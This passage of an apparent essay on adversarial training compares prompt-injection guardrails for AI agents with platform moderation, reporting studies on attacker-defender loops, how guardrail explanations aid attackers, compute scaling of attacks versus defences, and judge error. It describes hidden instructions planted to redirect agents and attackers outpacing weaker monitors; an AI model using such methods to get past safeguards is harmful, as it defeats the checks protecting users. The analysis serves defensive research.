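| Explanation under hand-written instructions | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation under learned rules | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The hand-written instructions already barred the guardrail from revealing how it detects attacks, but its explanations still helped attackers far more than they helped legitimate users. Some of the increase in attack success may have another cause, because explanations also raised it slightly, from 1.2% to 2.7%, on a benchmark of fixed attacks, which cannot respond to a message.

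The last row of the table combines two changes, because the learned rules cover both decisions and messages. Man and colleagues separated them in a further test with the stronger guardrail model. With learned decisions and a fixed refusal, attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time and the agent completed 60.1% of legitimate tasks. Replacing the fixed refusal with learned messages raised completed tasks to 86.1% and left attack success almost unchanged at 22.1%. Explanations can therefore be useful without being dangerous, but identifying which ones required an attacker that read them.

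I don't expect a platform to get the same result easily. In these tests the guardrail has a protected record of what the real user asked for, so it can remind the agent of that request without teaching the attacker anything. A platform has only the post, and its explanation goes to whoever wrote it, without the platform knowing whether that person is an honest user or an evader.

### A loop in which both sides improve

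The model underlying CoDeL's attacker never changed, and FORK's attacker had only four updates. OpenAI gave its attacker, GPT-Red, far more training, using about as much computing power as it uses for the later training of its main models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red learns to plant hidden instructions by playing against many defenders that learn at the same time.

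In a smaller controlled run, attack success dropped each time the defender learned to resist the current strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. Someone who stopped the run during a dip would have thought it had converged. Meanwhile, the defender improved almost steadily on separate tests, and later attackers were nearly always better than earlier ones against every saved defender. This matches the "both improved" row of the invented table. The researchers hope to keep using stronger defenders to help train stronger attackers.

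OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its main model in July 2026. After that training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time in one exercise with unfamiliar scenarios, though GPT-5.6 had already trained on this attacker's work. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across groups of attacks and scenarios held back from training, which included the strongest attacks. It also resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for a 2025 competition, but those people were targeting earlier models and had no chance to try again against GPT-5.6.

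A rising success rate can also mislead, because the attacks that succeed may be getting worse. In *CHASE* (2026), which put an attacker and a defender through three training cycles, the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, while the average score for how convincing its successful attacks were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. *CHASE* also treats a drop in the gain per cycle, from 23 percentage points to 10, as evidence that the game is converging. Two numbers are too few to show convergence, and the gain in FORK also shrank while the attacker kept finding new openings.

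### When both sides get more computing power

If more training keeps helping both sides, the outcome may depend on who benefits more from each extra unit of computing power. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured this on several tasks, including one close to moderation, deciding whether an email is spam. They trained classifiers of many sizes on attacks that had fooled them, then measured how much computing power an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. The results roughly follow

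*A* = *kD*<sup>*s*</sup>,

where *D* is the computing power spent on defence, *A* is what the attacker must then spend, and *k* and *s* depend on the model. If *s* is 1, an attacker who matches every doubling by the defender stays level.

Howe and colleagues found that *s* was below 1 for every model size they studied. If *s* were 0.5, for example, and the defender doubled its compute, the attacker would need only 41% more to keep the same success rate. If both doubled their compute, the attacker would succeed more often. But *k* was higher for larger models, so attacks on them took more compute to begin with. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, though it would have to hold well beyond the sizes they tested.

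Without this training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On the spam task, increasing the number of parameters more than fifty-fold in one case made the classifier easier to fool. After training, larger models were better at resisting attacks that differed modestly from those used in training, but no model reliably resisted attacks that differed more.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed these experiments, using a method registered in advance, to find how much computing power a defender needs to bring the success rate of an attack of *fixed* strength below 10%. For a spam classifier with *N* parameters, the amount grew as *N*<sup>0.60</sup>. The largest classifier had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest but needed only about 33 times as much computing power to defend. As a share of the computing power used to train the original model, defence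 fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

This is compatible with the earlier finding because a given attack takes relatively less compute to resist as models grow, but at any one size an attacker who can also use more compute still has the advantage. The exponent is uncertain because the smaller models went through more rounds of training under a different schedule, which probably inflated their compute use. Canale also found that training against a weaker attack never brought the stronger attack's success rate below 10% at any model size. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

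Attackers can also choose whichever working method needs the least computing power. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computing power an attack needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. When the target model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, that amount rose twenty-fold for the most demanding of three attacks but only 2.8-fold for the least demanding. Reporting only the twenty-fold increase would make the defender look much safer than it was.

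When measuring attack cost, both groups include the cost of running the defended model. That accounting doesn't fit a platform, which runs its own moderator. A larger moderator raises the platform's bill, while the evader spends time and pays for accounts and perhaps a model to write the posts.

The platform also has to check every post, so it uses small models for the easy cases. A scammer writing a few advertisements can afford a much better model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairings and found that attack success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Even a company that owns the best model in the world could lose that protection if it checks most posts with a model weaker than the evader's.

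### From agents to speech

In FORK's banking tasks, a program can check whether the money moved. Moderation has no such check for whether a post about a politician is harassment or satire, so a training loop for moderation needs a judge, and the judge's mistakes limit what the loop can measure.

Suppose the judge catches every real success but also counts 5% of failed attempts as successes. If the true success rate falls from 4% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 8.8% to about 6%. The measured rate can't fall below 5%, so the loop will appear to level off there however good the moderator becomes.

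Moderation decisions often have no correct answer. Two platforms could train on the same posts but use labels from different reviewers, who disagree about slurs that a group has reclaimed. Both training loops might settle but produce moderators that treat the same post differently. An AI agent's guardrail can check actions against the user's request and treat anything outside it as unauthorized, but a moderator has no comparable record of what a poster meant.

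Human evaders also differ from an attacker in a training loop, which has one goal and keeps trying until the run ends. People give up, copy a stranger's spelling, move to another site or decide that a joke is no longer worth the trouble. Their readers learn too, but none of the systems described here includes readers. Even GPT-Red, which comes from the largest of these loops, has had less training on drawing out forbidden content than on hidden instructions.

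Some of these differences favour the moderator. An evader's post has to make sense to people, whereas an instruction hidden from an agent's user only has to work on a machine. Platforms can also close accounts and withhold the moderator's full reasoning from evaders. Results from agents could therefore understate how well moderation works as easily as overstate it, and I don't see how to tell which from the experiments alone.

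A platform can use some of the same tests. It can save old moderators and run them on new posts, or run new moderators on old posts, as researchers did with SpamAssassin. But saved posts don't show how evaders would respond to a new rule.

It is also possible to freeze the moderator, at least for a while and in a community that has little contact with others. If the members' wording kept changing at the same rate, the moderator probably had not been driving the changes. The increasingly strange hashtag spellings on Instagram suggest this could happen.
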